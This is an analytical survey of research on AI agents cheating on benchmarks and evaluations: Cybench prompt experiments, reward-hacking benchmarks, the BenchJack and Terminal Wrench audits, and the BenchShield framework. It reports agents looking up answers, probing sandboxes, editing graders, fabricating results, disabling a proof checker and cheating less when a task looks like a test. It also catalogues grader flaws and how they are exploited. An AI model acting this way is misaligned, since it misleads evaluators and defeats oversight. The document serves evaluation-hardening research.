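Kouremetis and colleagues work at Dreadnode, an AI security company, and tested how much a model's instructions matter. They took the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench, which current models can often solve but not trivially, and ran 22 models from seven providers on them. Each model attempted each challenge once under each of three prompts:

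- The baseline prompt did not mention cheating.
- The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag online or in the task's infrastructure.
- The severe prompt listed prohibited actions, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

The agents had web search and up to 30 minutes per run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited all 1,518 transcripts. It tended to miss evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searched for suspicious patterns. Claude then reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. The analysis omits 23 runs in which Grok 4.20, under the standard prompt, stopped without making a valid attempt.

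| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |
| Clean solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with improper web searches | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs that probed infrastructure | 15 | 29 | 20 |

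At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and models with the same pass rate differed widely in how many challenges they solved without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but solved 8, 11 and 15 without cheating, respectively.

The clean solve rate can also greatly understate a model's ability. Opus 4.8 had 8 clean solves at baseline, but under the standard prompt it passed 20 challenges without cheating on any. Across all models, the clean solve rate rose by about ten percentage points with the standard prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating. This is a reasonable description of what happened in those runs, but the gap is too high an estimate of how far the benchmark overstated what models could do, because they could honestly solve at least 36%.

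The 37.1% figure also includes some passes that cheating may not have caused. The audit counted a web search as cheating if the query named the challenge or the competition, even if the search found nothing useful. A model could therefore make one fruitless search and solve the challenge by itself, and its pass would still be counted among the 78.

The baseline prompt also gave agents web search and no rule against looking up solutions, so its results are weak evidence of whether models will break a rule. By CAISI's definition, a measurement is still invalid if the model looked up the solution, because the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could hack the target. The severe prompt is a better test of rule-breaking, and models tried to cheat in 8.5% of those runs. In seven cases, the model's reasoning referred to the instruction against cheating before the model tried to cheat.

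Stricter prompts changed the kind of cheating as well as the amount, because they did much less to stop infrastructure probing than to stop improper web searches. Between the baseline and severe prompts, the number of runs with improper web searches fell by 84%, while the number that probed infrastructure rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not probed infrastructure at baseline did so under the severe prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have redirected some of the cheating, but an increase of five runs is weak evidence for this, since each combination of model, task and prompt had only one run.

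In this experiment, probing meant reading flags, task files or machine metadata from the agent's own sandbox. This crosses the trust boundary, but it is mostly a way to look up answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often models alter a grader or a record.

### Two tests that watch the grader

RewardHackingAgents gives agents more opportunity to tamper, because they can edit the program that scores their work. Each agent tries to raise the test score of a small machine-learning model by changing the code that trains it. The models assess credit risk, classify images or judge the sentiment of sentences. The benchmark detects tampering by checking whether the scoring program has changed and whether the reported score differs from one computed by trusted code. It detects leakage by logging which files the training program reads.

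Besides the scripted attacks, Atinafu and Cohen ran agents with an ordinary prompt to improve the score. These agents tried to alter the evaluator in half of the episodes and never read the held-out data during training. Without a safeguard on the evaluator, half of all episodes ended with a compromised result. Scoring with a protected copy reduced this to zero, although the median run took 25% to 31% longer.

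The figure of one half does not apply to current frontier models. Atinafu and Cohen used two small open models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model, and counted any change to the evaluation program as an attempt. They also pooled two agent designs in equal numbers, which would produce exactly one half for both language models if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. The effect of the safeguard is more informative because it held for both models and for scripted tampering.

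Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark covers a wider range of work. Its four families of tasks are building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing damaged files. Each has six steps, and in some runs an agent must complete a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. The tasks can be solved honestly, but they also contain shortcuts like those in ordinary benchmarks, such as answer data left near the task files. The prompt includes nothing about cheating, and the agents have no network access.

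The 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, had exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Sequence manipulation, in which an agent skipped required work and fabricated its results, was the most common type, at 31% of exploits. Leakage accounted for another 24%. Thaman checked the classifier's labels by reviewing 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

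Exploits became much more common when a chain reached its fifth step, the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman's explanation is that an agent has more reason to take a shortcut when it can't tell whether honest work will pass.

Thaman also ran the models in a hardened environment that restricted file access, varied intermediate outputs, verified each step and protected the files used for grading. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The agents received no new instructions or training, so the drop came from limits on what they could do in the environment.

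What the agents were able to do also explains much of the difference between these experiments. Dreadnode's agents had a search engine and mostly searched for answers, while Atinafu and Cohen's could edit the evaluator and did so. A model's rate of interference in one environment is therefore a poor guide to what it would do in another.

### Why estimates for Cybench run from 0.3% to 37.1%

Three studies have measured cheating on Cybench, and the highest headline figure is more than 100 times the lowest. The middle figure comes from the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, that study found that 16 of 464 successful runs involved public solutions or overwritten tests.

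| | CAISI | Meerkat | Dreadnode baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline rate | 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |
| Denominator | All logs | Successful runs | Successful runs |
| What counted | Passes that cheating produced | Passes that cheating produced | Passes with any sign of cheating |
| Models found cheating | 2 | 4 | 21 of 22 |

The denominators explain part of the difference. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes were 37.1% of its passes but 15.4% of its 506 baseline runs. The 15.4% is the figure to compare with CAISI's 0.3%, and it is still about fifty times higher.

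CAISI and Dreadnode also studied different models. CAISI's logs included older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only GPT-5 and its predecessor, o3, successfully used online solutions, and GPT-5 did so more often. Most of Dreadnode's models were newer, and newer models may be better at finding answers online. The choice of tasks could also matter, since CAISI used all 40 Cybench challenges and Dreadnode used only the 23 of medium difficulty.

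Both sets of agents could reach the internet, but CAISI's had to use general programming tools, whereas Dreadnode's had tools for searching the web and extracting text from pages. Dreadnode's baseline also had no rule against cheating, and Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the default instructions in other evaluations may already have suppressed some cheating. With the severe prompt, 5.9% of Dreadnode's passes involved cheating, fairly close to Meerkat's 3.4%.

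The auditors also used different criteria. CAISI reported a case only if cheating had led to the solution and a person had confirmed it. Dreadnode flagged searches as improper based on their apparent purpose, using a program designed to catch as many as possible. A stricter standard would lower Dreadnode's figure, and a broader one would raise CAISI's. Transcripts can also omit events on the host machine. Zheng and colleagues' BenchShield corpus addresses this limitation with 456 instrumented runs.

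Nobody has separated the effects of these factors. An evaluator could measure the effect of the auditing method by applying all three methods to one set of transcripts, and the effect of access to search tools by running the same models with and without them. For now, none of the three figures can be treated as the overall cheating rate for Cybench, and CAISI's 0.3% can't be assumed to hold for a current model with web search.

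AISI's results give another indication of how much the conditions matter. Its rates for three models can be set beside Dreadnode's, although the two used different tasks:

| Model | AISI | Dreadnode baseline | Dreadnode standard | Dreadnode severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |

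These are all rates of attempted cheating. Each model's rate in AISI's tests falls within the range that Dreadnode produced by changing only the prompt. GPT-5.4's rate is much higher than GPT-5.5's at Dreadnode's baseline but only slightly higher in AISI's tests.

### How far instructions help

Telling models not to cheat takes little effort and often works. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of attempts in Dreadnode's baseline, 65.2%, and made none under the severe prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues report that stricter instructions cut cheating on the 2025 impossible coding tasks from over 85% to as low as 1%.

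But the effect of the prompt depends on the model and the wording. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces an older test in which a model reward-hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. In Dreadnode's experiment, eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the severe prompt, and Qwen3 Coder Next attempted to cheat at the same 17.4% rate under all three prompts.

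A blog version of the Dreadnode study by Kouremetis (2026) says that the warnings made four models cheat more, but the full paper treats the increases as indistinguishable from noise. Two runs of the same model could differ by about four of the 23 challenges by chance, so the experiment can detect Opus 4.8's improvement but not small changes in either direction.

A stern warning may also discourage legitimate work. Opus 4.8's clean solves fell from 20 under the standard prompt to 14 under the severe one. That drop exceeds the four-challenge margin, but with 22 models to compare, it could still be chance, and the average clean solve rate barely changed. The standard prompt looks like a sensible default, but an evaluator who wants to measure a model's full ability should check that a harsher prompt doesn't reduce its clean solves.

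OpenAI reports a much larger effect from its production settings. After the July 2026 attack, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the harness and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that the original evaluation's conditions made the behaviour far more likely.

This result does not show that instructions solve the problem for evaluations. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the prompt may not account for the whole drop in attacks. "Can drop" also describes a favourable case, and OpenAI gives the ratio without the two underlying rates. The measure covers only attacks on infrastructure, but most cheating in OpenAI's training runs consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which could continue even if the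 attacks stopped.

Evaluators also often remove production safeguards, as OpenAI did in July. They can remove the filters against hacking the assigned target while keeping a rule against attacking the evaluation system, but the tested model may not obey that rule.

### Whether better training has solved the problem

Training can make reward hacking more or less common. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. The comparison rules out architecture as the cause, but it cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

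OpenAI has described how training can teach the behaviour. It asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the hidden library and copied it into its submission. The grader rewarded an exact match, which reinforced the copying. In a later review, OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the July attack.

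More recent models appear to misbehave less. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company credits changes throughout training, from the initial data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. The flags covered misbehaviour in general, not just interference with tests.

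In December, news outlets reported outside evidence that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The primary source is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 safety benchmarks that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

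The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise, but small differences among the best models are less meaningful. If Gray Swan ran each of 25 scenarios five times, a rate of 0.8% would be one run in 125, with a 95% interval extending to about 4.4%. The other percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 125, so the exact totals must be somewhat different. The tracker also defines reward hacking broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. A model's rate on such tasks may differ from its rate of tampering with a grader.

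The results show that frontier models cheat at different rates and that developers can reduce the behaviour. However, a low rate might not persist on harder tasks or when a model doesn't think it is being tested.

The harder variants in Thaman's benchmark kept the same shortcuts but took more work to solve without them, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate went from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the consistent direction across the models is. Evaluations of a frontier model's limits consist largely of tasks that are hard for it, so a rate measured on easy tasks will probably underestimate how often the model exploits shortcuts in those evaluations.

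The evidence about test awareness is more tentative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a few days of experiments in environments that deliberately offer a way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 cheated often, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%).

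Fable 5.2 may behave better when it recognises a test of its behaviour, in which case published cheating rates would understate how often it cheats elsewhere. But the added line may also have hinted that cheating was unwelcome, much like Dreadnode's warnings. Clearer rules will help in any evaluation if the model responds to hints about the rules, but if it responds to signs that someone is measuring its honesty, it may still cheat on an ordinary capability benchmark. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 exploited a flawed task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which looks like ordinary programming work. It also misdescribed some of its solutions, which peralice at first mistook for errors by the graders.

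METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because it suggested that worse tendencies would also be visible. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade monitoring. METR says that determining whether a low detected rate reflects greater honesty or better concealment requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

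### What a low rate means across tens of thousands of runs

Even after a real improvement, a large evaluation may still contain many incidents. If 0.8% of runs involve reward hacking, 20,000 runs will include 160 cases on average. If a change in training or instructions reduces the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the expected number in 20,000 runs falls from 200 to 2, but the chance of at least one is still 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86).

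How much the remaining cases matter depends on what they affect. A handful of false passes spread evenly over 20,000 runs would hardly change an average score, but they would matter more if they fell on the few difficult tasks that determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold. One containment breach can be serious on its own, because an agent that takes over a shared service can affect every other run that uses it.

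These calculations also assume that runs are independent, but in July 2026 they were not, because the agents shared their discoveries. Sharing makes incidents cluster, so a long series of clean runs is weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent runs would be.

Small tests cannot rule out low rates of cheating that would still matter at this scale. When a test finds no cases in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n. A model that did not cheat in 125 runs could still cheat in up to 2.4% of runs, or 480 times in 20,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs with no cases, and an auditing method able to detect one.

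## Audits that attack the benchmarks themselves

An auditor can attack a benchmark directly by trying to get full marks without solving any of the tasks. If the attack works, the benchmark has a flaw, even if no model has exploited it yet. Log reviews and prompt experiments can find a flaw only after a model has used it.

The crudest attack on a benchmark is to run an agent that does nothing. In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025) reported that such an agent outscored OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench, which tests how agents use tools while dealing with a user. In May 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, automated a much more aggressive version of this check.

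### How BenchJack works

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages. The agent first reads the benchmark's code and maps the places where a tested model's output reaches the grader. It then searches for flaws, using a list of eight known kinds and conventional tools that scan code for risky patterns. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible. The exploit's score is easier to check than a claim that some code is unsafe, so it gives the audit a clear test of success.

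The exploit may use only information and actions a model has during an ordinary evaluation. Wang and colleagues treat altering the benchmark beforehand as a different problem, cheating by the person who submits the result.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. The working exploits confirm only the flaws they use, so the total depends largely on its coding agent's judgement. WebArena, a test of web navigation, uses a language model to grade some answers. In the WebArena exploit, the program that stood in for the tested model also answered requests meant for the grading model, so that part of the result doesn't show what a tested model could do.

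But an audit can miss flaws. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that in April an earlier Berkeley agent scored 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computing. A month later, BenchJack passed all 369 OSWorld tasks.

### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived their eight classes from past incidents of reward hacking:

| Flaw | General example |
|---|---|
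| Poor isolation | The tests run in an environment the agent has modified |
| Answers within reach | The benchmark's public code includes the expected answers |
| Running the agent's text as code | The grader executes an answer that it should only read |
| A judging model swayed by the submission | The judge treats text in an answer as an instruction about how to grade it |
| Weak text matching | The grader accepts a long answer because the right word appears somewhere in it |
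| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader crashes, and the benchmark doesn't count the task as failed |
| Trusting the agent's output | The evaluator reads the score from a file the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or internet access that its task doesn't require |

The classes overlap, so the number of flaws in each means little. For example, the paper puts the main SWE-bench flaw under poor isolation in one place and under trusting the agent's output in another. The number of tasks each flaw affects is more informative. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw of the second kind can make the whole score meaningless. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make other flaws easier to exploit.

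The team also turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The questions include whether the grading code runs outside the agent's container, whether crashed tasks stay in the total, and whether an agent that submits nothing scores zero on every task. For each input to the grading code, a reviewer should ask what would happen if the agent controlled it.

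### What went wrong in SWE-bench

In SWE-bench, the evaluator applies the agent's changes to the code in a container, runs the tests there and reads the results. It restores the official test files before running the tests, but a submission could alter other parts of the container, including parts that affect the reported test results, and the evaluator accepted those results as correct. BenchJack passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by using the same submission for every task, even though that submission fixed nothing.

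The evaluator protected the test files but wrongly trusted the whole container after a submission had changed it.

OpenAI had already stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for other reasons. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The Chinese version, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), adds that at least 59.4% of the often-failed tasks OpenAI reviewed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Wang and colleagues misreport this finding, saying that the tests accepted incorrect solutions.

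### Which benchmarks could be repaired

Wang and colleagues next had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, and then ran BenchJack on the patched version. The original exploits mostly stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Passed by exploit before patching | Passed by exploit after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web navigation | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
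| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
| NetArena | Network management | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SkillsBench | Coding | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
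| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |

The team ran three rounds of patching and attack on the first four benchmarks. The share of hackable tasks, which an agent can pass without doing the work, fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The paper describes this as a fall from near 100%, but AgentBench started at only 33%.

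The patches held best where the grader's inputs came from a process or container the tested agent did not control. In Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE, the tested agent had administrator rights in the container that later ran the tests, so any check the patching agent added there depended on software the tested agent could replace. SWE-bench Verified gained a list of files that submissions could not change, but BenchJack got around it through a file not on the list. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign, with the tests in a separate, fresh container.

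An agent with internet access can recover MLE-bench's hidden answers even if the evaluator isolates its own copy, because the answers come from public data on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions.

A patch can also make the grader reject honest work, and BenchJack's loop has no separate check for this. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) add a third agent that tries to solve each patched task legitimately. They learned why this agent was needed from KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. In that test, they instead checked the patches against only one reference solution. The loop cut the success rate of unaided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to zero, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution from Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7. Relaxing two of the defences restored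 acceptance to 98% and 92% without letting the attacks succeed again.

With the third agent in place, Gemini's unaided attacks succeeded on 17% of 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, down from 39%, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some tasks could not be repaired at this level. One requires the agent to overwrite a file repeatedly so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

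### Flaws in individual tasks

BenchJack's most powerful exploits attack machinery that all of a benchmark's tasks share. Replacing that machinery would not fix flaws in the individual tasks. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) released *Terminal Wrench*, a dataset of tasks with such flaws, in April. They told three frontier models to look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks from five public command-line benchmarks without doing the work. More than 40,000 trials produced 395 candidate tasks, and a second round of attacks confirmed 331 of them as hackable.

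The dataset contains those tasks, along with 3,632 transcripts of successful hacks and 2,352 of legitimate solutions. The hacks came from models that were told to cheat, while BenchJack's exploits came from an auditor that had studied the grading code. In 62% of the hacks, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Only 12% replaced or patched system programs or standard software libraries. Moving the grader to another machine would not stop most of these hacks, because they worked by satisfying a weak test.

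Terminal Wrench found 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 hackable, while BenchJack passed every Terminal-Bench task it tried. The difference comes largely from what the attacker knew. BenchJack could read the grading code and needed only one flaw in the machinery the tasks share, but the models in Terminal Wrench started with only the task description. An evaluator who assumes a model has seen the benchmark's public code should plan for BenchJack's result.

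Even the number of hackable tasks depends on how researchers count. For the same 3,632 hacks, Zhong and colleagues, who include the Terminal Wrench team, report 323 hackable tasks, while *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 409. Both count 238 tasks from SETA, the largest source, so they differ only in their counts for the Terminal-Bench family. The resulting estimates of the share of tasks that are hackable range from 16% to 22%.

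The transcripts also let researchers test monitors. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, a judge based on GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agents' reasoning, and 44% when it saw only their actions and the outputs. The 82% figure is probably too high. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains that the agents' reasoning still refers to the instruction to hack, which would be absent if a model cheated unprompted.

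### What an exploit shows about a model's score

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show frontier models using BenchJack's exploits in normal evaluations, and that some of the exploits may be too difficult for a model to create. The audits measure how vulnerable benchmarks are, so finding out whether models exploit them requires examining actual runs.

BenchJack could pass every task in SWE-bench Verified without repairing anything, but faked test results probably account for very few of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes on the benchmark. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 805 of these passes. For each one, an AI auditor wrote new tests based on the task's instructions and kept only those that the reference solution passed. The auditor found that 7.6% of the passes violated a requirement, and some of these violations may be honest mistakes that the original tests missed.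 The method can't detect copied answers, since a correct copy would pass the new tests too.

Benchmarks can also give false passes without anyone attacking them. Yao and colleagues found violations in 34.4% of 4,487 passes across five benchmarks. The rate was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote new tests specifically to avoid weak ones. A benchmark that blocks every exploit could therefore still overstate what models can do. It could also understate their abilities. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests reject correct work and others because their tests accept incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

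*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, separately examines whether the benchmark can be exploited and whether agents exploit it in leaderboard runs. During development, agents were instructed to attack the benchmark, and the audit of leaderboard runs excludes those trials. The audit counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show what it was trying to do, and people checked every case.

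### Whether to publish the flaws

Publishing an audit could spread the behaviour it documents, because models learn from public text. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that training on documents about reward hacking induces reward hacking. People can also misuse the tools. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could use BenchJack to cheat on a public leaderboard or to probe the computers that host an evaluation.

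They reply that benchmark designers can use it first, to find and fix the flaws. Zhong and colleagues consider the added risk low because their attacks rely on models that anyone can already use. Secrecy would also offer limited protection, since BenchJack works from the benchmark's own code, which is usually public. Agents don't need a published guide either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a general way to produce valid ExploitGym flags within hours.

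Finding a flaw has sometimes led to repairs. The AI company Poolside found that agents could get solutions to tasks in all four agentic benchmarks in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), either from the version history or online. It removed the history from its own copies and offered the fixes to the official projects. In their *Leaderboard integrity update*, Terminal-Bench's maintainers promised to check every passing run with a judging agent, and to publish the judge so that submitters can test their own results first. Terminal-Bench has since adopted version numbers so that users can see when a grader has changed, for instance to close a loophole, and when old runs therefore need regrading.

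These examples support publishing exploits when maintainers can act quickly. The case is weaker when a benchmark needs a redesign, because a published exploit keeps working as long as people use the old version. Wang and colleagues' paper describes attacks that still succeed after patching and includes code for some of them.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which deals with prompts that defeat a model's safety training, proposes a compromise in which its developers publish aggregate results but give the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. An auditor of agent benchmarks could likewise name the benchmark, the kind of flaw and the share of tasks exposed, and send the working exploit only to the maintainers. Other researchers could not then check the auditor's figures.

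## Formal models and instrumented runs: which safeguards stop which kind of tampering

An audit can show that a benchmark is vulnerable to tampering, but closing one route often leaves another open. Evaluators need to know which kinds of tampering each safeguard stops, and whether the agent in a particular run tampered at all. In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues published BenchShield, which addresses both needs. It combines a formal model of how an evaluation produces a score with instruments that record what happens during a run. The researchers tested BenchShield on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench (a varied set of agent tasks) and ClawsBench (office work in simulated services).

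### Six stages and seven conditions

BenchShield divides every evaluation into the same six stages:

1. **Setup:** the system prepares or resets the environment.
2. **Agent phase:** the agent works on the task.
3. **Handoff:** the agent's submission passes to the grader.
4. **Outcome computation:** the grader decides whether the submission passes.
5. **Reward collection:** the harness reads the score.
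6. **Release:** the system makes logs, feedback or saved files available, sometimes to later runs.

Zheng and colleagues worked backwards from known attacks, asking what influence the agent had on each result and at which stage it got through. They put two attacks under the same condition only if the same evidence would reveal both and the same repair would stop both. This produced seven conditions:

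| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| I1 Observation | Protected information stays hidden from the agent | The agent reads the answer file |
| I2 Authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the grader | The agent alters software that the tests rely on |
| I3 Handoff | Work reaches the grader only through declared files | An undeclared file reaches the grader with the submission |
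| I4 Reward provenance | The score comes from the grader's trusted output | The harness reads the score from a file the agent can write |
| I5 Failure handling | A crash, timeout or garbled result never counts as a pass | The grader crashes and the harness records a pass |
| I6 Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files don't leak secrets or affect later runs | An agent finds files from an earlier run |
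| I7 Semantic adequacy | A pass means that the agent did what the task intended | The grader accepts a wrong answer because it contains the right word |

A pipeline can meet one condition and fail another, for example by keeping its tests secret but recording a crash as a pass. Attacks also combine failures. In the runs Zheng and colleagues studied, the most common combination began with control of something that belonged to the grader (I2) and ended with a score from an untrusted source (I4).

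### What the model checker establishes

Zheng and colleagues wrote the model in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can move from one state to another. The model tracks a few facts about a run, such as its current stage, what the agent has seen or changed, and where the score came from. A program called TLC then explores every state this finite model can reach.

TLC checks that a safe configuration never violates any of I1 to I6. It also checks that an honest run can still finish, because a model in which nothing can happen would trivially have no violations. When the researchers turn off a safeguard, TLC should find a sequence of events that leads to a violation.

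These results apply only to the formal model and don't show that a real container enforces the permissions the model assumes. Evaluators must trust the host, the container software, and the parts of BenchShield that record evidence, isolate the grader and issue verdicts. A bug in any of these BenchShield parts could cause it to certify a bad run, and Zheng and colleagues say they should stay small enough to audit. The whole implementation adds about 34,000 lines of Python, some of it outside these trusted parts.

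Each task also needs a description that maps its files onto the formal model, marking which are secret, which the agent may see and which it should submit. BenchShield derives most of this description automatically and treats missing information as a gap in the evidence.

The proof does not cover I7, because the formal model can record that someone must judge whether a pass is meaningful but can't make that judgment. BenchShield gives that question to language models, each of which sees only the evidence relevant to its part. Their labels can count against a run but can't change the recorded events.

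### Two false passes from an isolated grader

Both main examples come from Terminal-Bench 3. According to Terminal-Bench, this version runs the grader in its own container and copies in only the files the agent was supposed to produce. The agents could not edit the grader, yet both received full marks without doing the intended work.

In the proof task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks each proof. The agent's submission turned off the kernel check and supplied an invalid proof. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch using the declared submission, as its designers intended. But the submission included the setting that disabled the check, so the rebuilt project did not check the proof.

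The agent had gained control of part of the check (I2) and delivered the change through the permitted handoff (I3), so the pass did not mean that the theorem was true (I7). I4 still held because the score came from the grader. Isolation could not have prevented this, since the grader had to use what the agent sent. Rejecting any submission with that setting would fix this case, but Zheng and colleagues argue that the benchmark should instead define which kinds of content may influence the check.

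In the data-matching task, an agent had to match a telecom company's billing records that belonged to the same customer. It found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answer labels and converted them into the required format. The submission passed all ten tests. It had the right name, format and content, and it arrived by the permitted route. The violation had happened earlier, when the agent saw the labels (I1). A grader that only compares a file with the correct answers can't detect how the agent produced it.

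### Exposure, use and the four verdicts

Another agent attempted the same matching task honestly, by building a program that worked from the supplied records, and got the same score. The leaked labels were equally accessible in both runs, but only one agent used them.

BenchShield looks for exposure before a run starts. It reads the task's files and settings, then traces how the agent's control, protected information, failures and leftover data could spread through the six stages. If any of these can reach a point where it would break a condition, BenchShield reports an exposed path. During the run, it records which paths the agent takes. It then gives one of four verdicts, separately from the score:

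- **Checked:** the required evidence is present and the run satisfies the checks.
- **VectorExposed:** the task offers a way to cheat, but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
- **AgentViolation:** the agent used a forbidden route or tried to.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence is missing or contradictory, or BenchShield doesn't support the setup.

Evaluators have reason to repair a task if its labels are exposed, and to question a run if the model used them. An evaluator who didn't distinguish exposure from use would either discard an honest run whose answers match the labels or, having seen only honest runs, leave the labels online for the next model.

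AgentViolation also covers attempts that fail. In one SkillsBench task, an agent lacked permission to write to the graded folder, so it got the sandbox's management service to place a file there. The grader rejected the file and the score was zero, but the agent had still crossed the boundary. The management service didn't appear in any of the task's files, so nobody could have found this route by reading them. Any benchmark with the same sandbox configuration has the same flaw.

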